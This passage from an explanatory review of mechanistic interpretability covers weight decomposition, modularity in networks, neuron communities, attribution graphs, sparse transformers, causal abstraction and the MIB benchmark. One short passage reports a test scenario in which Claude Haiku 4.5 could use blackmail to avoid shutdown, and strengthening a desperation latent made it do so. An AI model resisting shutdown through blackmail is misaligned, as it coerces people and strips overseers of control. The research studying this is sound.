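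A more direct check is to repeat the decomposition with different random starting values. The closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 for the read directions and 0.48 for the write directions. Multiplying the two numbers for each pair gives the similarity of the rank-one matrices, which averaged 0.28. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.01, so the runs partly agree, but most subcomponents in one run have no close counterpart in another. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, reached 0.81, while those trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, reached 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a subcomponent can describe the computation correctly even if another run doesn't find it.

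All of these methods also assume that mechanisms combine by addition in the weights, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. This assumption approximately holds in their toy models, but they consider it an open empirical question whether it holds in real networks.

### Data, settings and cost

Weight decomposition still depends on data, because a component's importance is always measured on some input. If two mechanisms are always active together on the training text, training does little to separate them. If a mechanism responds to a phrase that never appears in the text, the components must still include its weights, but nothing in training would give it a component of its own. This seriously limits the method's use for finding behavior that a model shows only in unusual circumstances.

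The results also depend on how strongly training penalizes importance. In the compressed-computation model, too weak a penalty left many subcomponents active for a single input, while too strong a penalty broke the rank-50 mechanism into about 100 pieces, close to APD's result. In APD's formula for description length, α sets how much rank adds to the length, and it has a similar effect. When α is zero, the shortest description is the whole network as one component, and when α is very large, every component has rank one. Which decomposition is simplest therefore depends on the setting. For VPD, the penalty on importance and the two learning rates usually need the most tuning.

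Decomposing even a tiny model takes a lot of computation. The network that predicts the importances has about 540 million parameters, going by its published dimensions, or eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model did. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training this network took about twice as much computation as training the model, not counting the adversary's extra runs. Researchers could save computation by decomposing a model for one kind of text at a time, but they would then find only the mechanisms that this text uses.

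## Whether features and mechanisms group into modules

Even a perfect list of a model's parts would be too long to read. People understand other complicated things, such as cars and computer programs, by studying one module at a time, which works because each module depends little on the rest. A network whose units all had clear meanings might still have no modules, since every unit could interact with every other.

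### Three kinds of module

A module is a group of units that interact strongly with one another and weakly with everything else. A structural module has many connections inside it and few leading out. A functional module is a group whose removal damages one ability and leaves the others intact. The members of a semantic module share a topic.

A group can be one of these kinds of module without being the others. Suppose six neurons in six different layers each make words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing all six would damage that ability, so they form a functional module even if they aren't connected to one another. If two groups, each tightly connected internally, did the same job, removing either one alone would do no harm. Latents for chess openings and chess champions would be active in the same articles even if neither affected the other.

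### Scoring a division into modules

For structural modules, researchers treat the network as a graph of units and links. A common measure is the physicist Mark Newman's modularity score, which compares the share of links that fall inside the groups with the share expected by chance:

Q = Σ over groups ( L_c/L − (D_c/2L)² )

Here L is the total number of links, L_c is the number inside group c, and D_c is the number of link ends attached to the group's units. Cutting every link in half and rejoining the ends at random would put a fraction of about (D_c/2L)² of the links inside group c.

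Take two triangles of units joined by one link. There are 7 links, 3 in each triangle and 1 between them, and each triangle has 7 of the 14 link ends. Treating each triangle as a group gives

Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 2 × (0.429 − 0.25) ≈ 0.36

Putting all six units in one group gives 0, and moving one of the two joining units into the other group gives 0.12.

Some other scores let the researcher choose how fine the groups should be. The constant Potts model counts the links inside each group and subtracts a penalty γ for every pair of units in it. The two triangles score 6 − 6γ, while a single group of all six units scores 7 − 15γ. The best division is one large group if γ is below 1/9, the two triangles if γ is between 1/9 and 1, and six separate units if γ is above 1. The number of modules therefore depends partly on the choice of γ, much as the number of latents depends on the size of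 the dictionary.

### What counts as a connection

The modules found in a neural network can depend on how researchers turn the network into a graph. They can link two units because there is a large weight between them, because they are active on the same text, or because changing one affects the other. A large weight may have no effect if the two neurons are never active together. Weights also depend on arbitrary scales. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes a graph built from weights but not the network's output.

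Counting connections between neurons can also hide modules of features. For example, one layer might represent cats and cars, and the next pets and vehicles. Cats feed only into pets and cars only into vehicles, each with a weight of 1. If every feature has its own neuron, the graph has two separate links and Q = 0.5. If the first layer's features are instead rotated by 45 degrees, both of its neurons respond to both cats and cars. Ignoring the activation function, each of these neurons then needs a link to both neurons in the next layer to perform the same computation, with weights of 0.71 or −0.71. All four links are equally strong, so no division of the neurons gives a Q above zero.

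In this example, rotating the neurons back would reveal the modules again, which no rotation could do for features in superposition.

### Clusters in the weights

The early searches used neurons and weights anyway. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, studied image classifiers, linking neurons in adjacent layers by the absolute value of the weight between them. Their measure, the normalized cut, is

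n-cut = Σ over groups (weight of links leaving the group / weight of all link ends in the group)

A lower value means cleaner modules. The two triangles score 1/7 + 1/7, or 0.29. Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups, for which a random division would score about 11.

Simple networks for recognizing digits and clothing scored 10.2 to 10.4 before training, and training lowered the score in all but one of the conditions tested. But a few large weights can create clusters by accident, so the researchers also compared each trained network with copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, were often more modular than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Several large photo classifiers were more modular than 99 of their 100 copies.

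These comparisons show that training arranges weights in a somewhat modular way, but not that the result is very modular. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier study of the same kind, describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

 Five of its ten networks for classifying small color photographs were less modular than every one of their 320 shuffled copies.

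An experiment by Filan and colleagues suggests that networks become more modular when they can process parts of the input separately. They trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. Some networks had to add two different digits, which they could do by processing each half separately. Others saw the same digit in both halves. Relative to their shuffled copies, the networks that had to add were more modular than the others. Filan and colleagues also trained for modularity directly by adding a penalty to the loss, and lost little accuracy, but they tested this only on a very small network and images of 49 pixels.

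### Latents that are active together

Superposition should be less of a problem for SAE latents than for neurons, because the SAE gives features their own units. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped about 16,000 latents from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. They linked two latents if both tended to be active within the same 256 tokens. When they divided the latents into two groups, one was for code and mathematics and the other for ordinary English. With three groups, the English latents split again, roughly into one group for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

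Latents in the same group also tended to have similar directions. The match was 954 standard deviations better than chance in one test and 74 in another. With thousands of latents, even a weak match can be many standard deviations from chance, so these numbers do not measure how cleanly the groups separate. Li and colleagues tried five ways of measuring how often latents occur together. All five produced a group for code and mathematics, but the boundaries between the other groups varied.

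Such groups are semantic modules, and they may reflect the text more than the model's computation. For example, Prieto and colleagues found clusters of related words in networks that only compressed lists of words.

Such clusters form partly because they need smaller weights. To keep d features apart and filter out the interference with a ReLU, a network needs a direction of about length one for each feature, so its squared weights add up to about d. If it keeps only the m strongest patterns of co-occurrence, the squared weights add up to m. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, that is a tenth as much. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, therefore favors clusters. Prieto and colleagues saw clear clusters with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800, and adding weight decay brought the clusters back. A cluster of directions in a language model could arise in the same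 way even if the model doesn't use its members together.

### Neurons that work together

Finding functional modules requires interventions. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, carried them out on a large scale at Goodfire, using Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 10 million prompts, they estimated every MLP neuron's influence on the model's top prediction as

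|activation × gradient of the log probability of the predicted token|

and kept the five most influential neurons in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared on these lists together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They then grouped the linked neurons with the constant Potts model at six settings of γ, and called the groups communities.

Next they tested communities of up to 128 neurons on another 10 million prompts. A community explained a layer's contribution to a prediction if it met three conditions:

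- Removing the community changed the prediction substantially.
- Removing nearly all of the layer's MLP neurons also changed it substantially.
- Keeping the community and removing nearly all the others left the prediction almost unchanged.

A few neurons that are influential on over a fifth of all prompts stayed on in the second and third tests.

One community does the job in the earlier example of "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in that word, removing six neurons in six layers changed the probability of the model's top prediction by 0.42 on average. Keeping those six and four of the always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, changed it by only 0.08. Other communities have quite different jobs:

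| Job | Neurons | Layers | End of the prompt | Top prediction before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 | "five envelopes so that there" | "are", then "is" |
| Copying a name from earlier text | 7 | 4 | "should check the" | "Delta", then "location" |
| Multiplication | 42 | 4 | "799 = 17 x" | 47, then 43 |
| The phrase "each other" | 6 | 5 | "come together to help" | "each", then "their" |

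The full "an" community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of these ended in "an". This is good evidence that the neurons perform one function together. It doesn't quite show that removing them would harm nothing else, because a prompt that depended on these neurons and many others would fail the third condition and not be counted.

The neurons within a community can also be redundant. Removing any one of the six "an" neurons, even the one that works best alone, barely affected the prediction, but removing three could seriously damage it. A search that removed neurons one at a time would have missed this module. In the copying community, by contrast, removing a single neuron ruined the prediction.

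Communities explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the test prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. A single community explained the contributions of at least 12 layers on 3.3% of the prompts. The rest of the network was running normally, so even these communities do not account for the whole prediction. Most of the explained prompts involved simple behavior. A language model classified 31% of them as common phrases, 20% as suppressing particular tokens, 19% as formatting and 15% as grammar. It classified 3% as retrieving information and computing.

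The method looks only at the last token of a prompt, so it misses modules that work across several positions. At each setting of γ, it also assigns every neuron to a single group, even if the neuron takes part in several computations.

### Attribution graphs and supernodes

An attribution graph covers all the positions in a prompt, but only that one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that Anthropic uses. This version replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents each read from one layer and can write to every later MLP's output. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs, and the transcoder's errors. The strength of a link between two latents is the first one's direct contribution to the second, calculated much as for ordinary transcoders. With the attention patterns held fixed, a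 latent's incoming links add up to its input, so these links fully account for why the latent is active in the replacement model.

The original model may work differently from the replacement. On prompts that an 18-layer model got right without being very confident, its replacement chose the same next token about half the time. Adding the errors back makes the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, but this does not ensure that the two models use the same mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed latents in the original model and found that the effects generally agreed with the graph, with some deviations.

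The graph for a short prompt can have millions of links. Removing the least influential parts cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behavior that the graph explains. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so researchers merge similar latents by hand into "supernodes". In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the simplified graph, supernodes for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed supernodes that promote each word's first letter, and these feed a supernode that promotes "DAG".

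Merging latents requires judgment because no rule determines which differences matter. One latent might promote a D at the start of an acronym, and another a D in the second position. Merging them makes sense when explaining how the model chooses letters, but not when explaining how it orders them. Merging can also hide opposing effects. If one latent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 2, a single arrow from their supernode shows only the net effect of 1. The Anthropic team applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

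Other researchers have automated the grouping. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a system in which a language model reads the latents' descriptions and forms the supernodes. By automated measures, its groupings were as interpretable as human ones. On 100 prompts that required an intermediate fact to reach a capital city, the system produced a supernode for that fact 97 times. This test had a known answer, whereas agreement with human groupings might only mean that people and language models sort descriptions alike. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* instead uses fixed rules to group latents by how they respond to prompts about chosen concepts. This makes the grouping easier to repeat, but showing that a group works as a unit still requires intervening on it.

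### Experts and reserved parts

Developers can try to build modules into a model instead of searching for them. A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into small MLPs, called experts, and its router sends each token to only a few of them. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested whether this division reduces superposition, using versions of the toy model from Elhage and colleagues. They compressed 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With the total size fixed, models with more experts had fewer features per dimension. Features in different experts also cannot interfere with each other when the router uses one expert at a time.

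The experts partly specialized. In models with ten experts, an expert that represented one feature without overlap handled 10% of all inputs, 18% of inputs containing that feature, and 67% of inputs containing only that feature. But 46% of the experts did not represent any feature without overlap.

The dense model's loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower than that of the mixtures of experts at every level of sparsity, and the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. This disadvantage may not apply to language models, where developers choose mixtures of experts because they need less computation for a given total size. Mixtures of experts may not have cleaner features in language models either, because the study used independent artificial features and no attention.

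Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets the developer choose the divisions instead of having a router learn them. For selected training examples, a mask blocks updates to all but a chosen part of the network. If text about viruses can update only one block of neurons, the model should store much of its knowledge of viruses there, and deleting the block should remove that knowledge. The method can work even if the developer labels only some of the relevant text, because the block also becomes useful on unlabeled text, which reduces the pressure to learn the same thing elsewhere. The masks take little computation. The drawback is that deleting the block also removes anything in it that was useful for other subjects.

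### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took a more drastic approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and measured how small a circuit could be and still perform each of 20 simple tasks. On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about a sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same loss.

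One circuit determines whether a model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP detects quotation marks and another distinguishes the two types. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 links, but its main components have 41 links to the rest of the network. Most of these components' connections are therefore outside the circuit, so a small circuit is not necessarily a structural module.

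Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Predicting an error on new inputs is much stronger evidence for a circuit than reproducing the behavior used to find it.

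A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be interpreted one at a time, which was not true of dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the best dense ones. The researchers have also begun training sparse models to imitate dense ones layer by layer. In early tests, they changed a readable unit in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one, and the dense model's output shifted as intended.

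### Legible transformers

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) restricts what the units compute instead of how many connections they have. Each MLP unit combines two detectors, A and B, with values between 0 and 1. It outputs either A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). Oskin puts a similar constraint on the values that attention moves.

These units are easiest to read if the detectors stay close to 0 or 1. A penalty of v(1 − v) on each value v encourages this, but its average is

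average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the detector's average value. The penalty is zero for a useful detector that is 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, but also for a useless one that is always 0. In practice it made most of the detectors useless. Oskin fixed this by also penalizing any detector whose value varied too little. In the best version, 78% of the MLP detectors were both decisive and responsive to the input.

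A further penalty on correlations between detectors changed how the units were connected:

| Strength of the penalty | Average correlation | Inputs needed to describe a unit | Units that read a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 2.2 | 20.8 |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 14.9 | 1.4 |

Without the penalty, changing one concept meant editing a group of units that were active together, typically 562 of them, and the change spread to everything that took input from them. With the strongest penalty, editing one unit was enough, and the side effects were about a hundred times smaller. This made the concepts more separate in the functional sense. But each unit needed about seven times as many inputs, so the network did not become simpler overall. The penalty also produced independent units rather than larger modules.

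The models performed about as well as a conventional transformer of the same size, and the correlation penalty did not measurably reduce performance. Oskin tested only models with 125 million parameters, trained each version once, and found that training became unstable when too much of the MLP used the new units. Oskin also did not test unusual inputs, where the models could perform worse because sharing parts may help a model combine familiar concepts in new ways.

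### How clean the divisions need to be

Some researchers doubt that large models divide cleanly into modules. Reusing a part is efficient, and a part used in many computations connects them. In Oskin's models without the correlation penalty, as many as 1,200 units read a single concept. Abstract concepts stayed spread over many units even though the design made each unit readable. Gao and colleagues also found concepts spread over several nodes in their sparse models, especially on harder tasks, and think more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

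The failure to find modules is weaker evidence, because it depends on the method. Shilov and colleagues could explain at most 5.7% of prompts with any single setting of γ, but 10.3% when they combined all six. Better units or overlapping groups might raise this further. Some parts of the computation may also have more structure than others. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a variety of models have two distinct phases, one of which relies on a small set of components, mostly in early layers.

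A module can be useful without being completely separate. Nine neurons can explain much of why a model wrote "are" instead of "is", even if some of them also do other things. Deleting an ability requires more separation, because the module must contain nearly all of that ability and little else. So far the evidence supports partial modularity, mainly for frequent and narrow behavior such as grammar and formatting. There is much less evidence of modularity in reasoning and planning, where people would most need modules to make the computation manageable.

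## When a higher-level description is true of the network

A label such as "promotes the word 'are'" describes many small parts of a network, and a person can understand it because it leaves out nearly all the detail. Descriptions in terms of beliefs or plans leave out even more. Such a description may fit everything a model writes and still be wrong about how the model produces it, so researchers need a way to test it against the network's internal states.

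### Three meanings of "level"

The level of abstraction of a description is how much detail it leaves out. Two other things also go by the name of levels.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three kinds of question about any system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some form, perhaps as decimals, and follows steps suited to that form, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits carry out those steps. For deception in a language model, the corresponding questions are what counts as lying, how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and which parts of the network do this. The paper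 argues that interpretability research has concentrated on the last question and neglected the first.

Marr's levels differ in the question they address, not in the amount of detail. An account of an algorithm can be coarse ("it adds the numbers in two steps") or fine (every carried digit), and an account of the hardware can describe a whole layer or one weight. The depth of a layer is separate from both Marr's levels and the amount of detail, so a neuron in the last layer is as fine a unit as one in the first, even if it responds to something more abstract.

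Whether a network carries out a particular algorithm depends on how Marr's second level, the algorithm, fits with his third, the implementation. A network's correct answers don't show which algorithm it uses, because different algorithms can give the same answers.

### Swapping one variable

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple account of a complicated system is true, and it includes an experiment for testing such an account. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, holds this partial sum in a certain part of its activations, L, and then adds z.

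The experiment, called an interchange intervention or activation patching, uses two inputs. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6. The source input is (4, 5, 6), whose partial sum is 9. The researchers run the network on the source and record L. They then run it on the base, but overwrite L with the recorded values. If the hypothesis is right, the network adds 9 to the base's 3 and outputs 12.

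The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every such swap gives the output the algorithm predicts, for every variable in the algorithm and every pair of inputs. Real networks rarely meet this standard fully, so researchers report the share of swaps that give the predicted output, called interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to partial matches and describes sparse autoencoders and steering in the same terms.

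A single swap proves little. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so the output would be 12 if L held the sum of any two of the numbers. The source (2, 4, 7) separates the possibilities:

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 8 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
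| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies this kind of test to GPT-2 small, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It compares five hypotheses at each layer: the model has not yet added anything, it has added a particular pair (one hypothesis for each of the three pairs), or it has added all three numbers.

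Even with the better source, swapping all of L cannot show whether L holds the sum of x and y or holds x and y separately, because the swap would have the same effect in either case.

A probe would be weaker evidence than a swap. It could read z from L only because L varies with z, even if the network never used that information. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network in which this happens.

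### Finding the variable in the activations

A variable may be spread over several neurons, so researchers have to find it before they can swap it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false, using two hidden units:

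h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1. Suppose we guess that h₁ holds p, and we test this with p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = q = 1 as the source. If the guess is right, replacing the base's h₁ with the source's should change the answer to "true". But h₁ + h₂ becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false".

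The guess fails only because the hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives one coordinate equal to p and another equal to q. Swapping the p coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. For a base activation h_b and a source activation h_s, it forms

h′ = h_b + P(h_s − h_b)

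where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen subspace. The network continues from h′, and training adjusts the subspace until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers choose the number of dimensions for each variable, though Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, developed a version that learns this too.

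Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that was given two pairs of objects and had to answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. Their hypothesis was that the network computed whether each pair matched and then compared the two results. In the first layer, DAS reached an accuracy of 100%, while a search over groups of neurons reached 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then searched the subspace for "the first pair matches" and could not find the identity of the first object there, so the network had apparently reduced the pair to whether its objects matched.

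The same check on the language model BERT gave the opposite result. The researchers had trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for "the first word implies the second", again with 100% accuracy. But this subspace split almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, as L might hold x and y, and the implication was the researchers' summary of the two words. A perfect score therefore does not guarantee that a subspace represents the variable it is named after.

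### The triviality objection

DAS looks only for subspaces, but the theory permits any reversible mapping between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this much freedom the test becomes empty. Their theorem has five premises:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
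3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
4. The network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network and the algorithm give the same answers on ordinary inputs.

It follows that some mapping makes every swap turn out as the algorithm predicts. Roughly, the mapping can work as a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, by the second premise, so the mapping can assign it the correct value of every variable in the algorithm. By the third premise, some activation leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts after a swap, so the mapping can send the swapped values to that activation. A network that had only memorized the answer to every addition problem would therefore pass the test for partial sums, because the mapping would send "partial sum 9, third number 3" to an activation that leads to 12.

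The premises are not very restrictive. Sutter and colleagues show that the second premise almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third premise can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

A mapping may exist but be impossible to find, so the researchers tried to learn one with a reversible neural network instead of a rotation. On the task with two pairs of objects, the learned mapping reached over 80% accuracy even when the network under study was untrained.

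They also used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. Of the Pythia models tested, only the two largest learned this task. Yet the learned mappings reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size, so the mappings must have supplied much of the computation. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because an untrained model violates its fifth premise.

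Linear mappings gave more sensible results. In the largest model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. A sufficiently complex mapping was nearly perfect throughout training.

### Restricting the mapping

The natural response is to allow only linear mappings, since a network's next layer can easily use information in a linear subspace. If the network stores a variable nonlinearly, however, DAS may miss it and researchers may reject a correct algorithm. Superposition causes a further problem, because swapping one feature also changes the reading of any feature whose direction overlaps with it.

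Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. Even linear mappings are not entirely reliable, since the ones they tested sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. They think a network implements every algorithm that some mapping can match to it, but that few of these algorithms explain anything. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training, and an algorithm is unlikely to do this if its mapping has little to do with how the network works. They report no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a variable from an algorithm nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks can do so.

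Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. Their learned mapping failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Prediction on new inputs is a better criterion than linearity because researchers can apply it without first knowing how the network encodes its variables, and because it can also expose a bad linear mapping.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) shows that many algorithms can match the same network. Some of them can be true together because they describe the same computation at different levels of detail. In the task with two pairs, for example, an algorithm that includes only the first comparison scored up to 99%, and it is a coarser version of the algorithm that includes both.

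### A scale of claims

Most claims about features are more modest than a complete algorithm. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Level | Claim about the feature | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations contain some information about it | A probe does better than a guess made without the activations |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of reader can recover its value accurately | A probe of that kind has a low error |
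| 3. Identification | The direction found is the feature's own | An SAE recovers known directions in artificial data |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model still works when a reconstruction replaces the activation | The loss rises only slightly |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behavior by the claimed route | Removal, steering or swapping |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to | Correct predictions for new interventions and inputs |

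Probes alone reach only the second level. SAEs are meant to reach the third, but researchers usually score them on reconstruction, which can be good even when almost all the directions are wrong. Strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge latent was an experiment at the fifth level. A high DAS score on swaps like those used in training is also evidence for the fifth level, while success with new names or a new type of sentence would be evidence for the sixth. The bracket-counting circuit from OpenAI's sparse models also came close to the sixth level, because researchers used it to predict errors on long lists before anyone had looked for them.

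A claim at one level does not necessarily imply the claims at lower levels. For example, steering along a direction may change behavior even if the direction mixes two features.

### Similar labels, different effects

The gap between the lower levels and the fifth matters in practice. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two transcoder latents that are active when a model answers a question about the color of grass. Both respond to text about green and promote words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

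The second latent feeds later latents for hexadecimal color codes. It had no effect on the answer to the original question, but when the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing the latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar latents, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that the right latent always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Given only the texts that most activated each latent, which is the usual basis for labeling latents, Claude scored 0.457. This is little better than chance, though the groups were chosen to be hard. Adding the words that each latent promotes and the later latents it feeds improved the score to 0.355.

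The same problem arose with several latents related to desperation. In a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Strengthening one of these latents made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not, although their labels looked equally alarming.

### Interventions that mislead

Even an intervention that changes behavior can be misleading. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that can arise when researchers swap only a subspace. Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the first coordinate is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second coordinate, which is zero on all real text.

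Now swap along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), with an English base (−1, 0) and a French source (1, 0). The formula for DAS gives

h′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is no longer zero, so the output changes, but only when the languages differ. Swapping both coordinates instead gives (1, 0), which has no effect. A researcher who saw only the first result could easily mistake the diagonal for the model's feature for French.

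DAS can find such directions because it searches for whatever changes the output as predicted. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), the method is supposed to set aside a separate subspace for activity that does not affect behavior. The first coordinate belongs in that subspace, but the diagonal mixes it with the second. People often prefer swaps to other interventions because swaps insert only values that the network produces, but the swap in this example creates the state (0, 1), which never occurs on real text. Comparing a partial swap with a complete one reveals the problem here. Wu and colleagues published a reply to Makelov and colleagues' argument.

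Interventions can also miss real causes when several neurons do the same job, like the six "an" neurons in Llama.

### The MIB benchmark

Researchers used to choose their own tasks and metrics for testing each new method, which made the results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with two parts, one for circuits and one for variables.

In the first part, a method ranks a model's connections by importance. The researchers build circuits from the top 0.1% of connections, the top 0.2% and so on, and replace the values of the remaining connections with those from a different input. The method's score is how far the circuits' faithfulness is from 1, averaged over all sizes, so lower is better. On Llama 3.1 8B, random rankings scored about 0.74. The best methods scored 0.01 on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, but 0.18 on difficult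 science questions.

A circuit can reproduce a model's behavior without containing the right connections. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained another model to contain a known circuit and measured how often each method ranked a true connection above a false one. The best method did so 81% of the time. The method that measures each connection's effect directly did so only 28% of the time, which is worse than chance, although it had produced almost perfectly faithful circuits for GPT-2. The researchers suggest that it did poorly because it used fewer examples and tested connections one at a time.

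The second part uses swaps to test hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32, because the source has nothing to carry. The table gives the accuracy in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, taken from the fuller results in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

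| What the researchers swapped | A city's country | The carried one | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 64% | 65% | 91% |
| Selected entries of the activation vector | 59% | 58% | 73% |
| Selected SAE latents | 57% | 55% | 65% |
| Whole activation vector | 53% | 45% | 68% |

SAE latents did no better than the individual entries of the residual stream, which need not mean anything on their own. DAS did best, but it has the advantage of fitting its subspace to the variable being tested, while an SAE learns its latents without using that variable.

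The carried 1 in addition is an example of a plausible description that fits a model's answers better than it fits the model's internal states. Llama got 96% of the additions right, and the benchmark excluded the ones it got wrong, yet at most 65% of the swaps worked. The model may not use a single carry variable, or it may keep one somewhere the search did not cover.

Later entrants improved on DAS by adding a nonlinear step. This raised the score for a city's country from 64% to 79%, but left the score for the carried 1 at 65%. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, which is a practical version of Sutter and colleagues' objection. Since the score for the carried 1 didn't improve, the results suggest that this method cannot learn an arbitrary variable on its own. Running it on an untrained Llama would test this more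 directly.

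## Broad and narrow features

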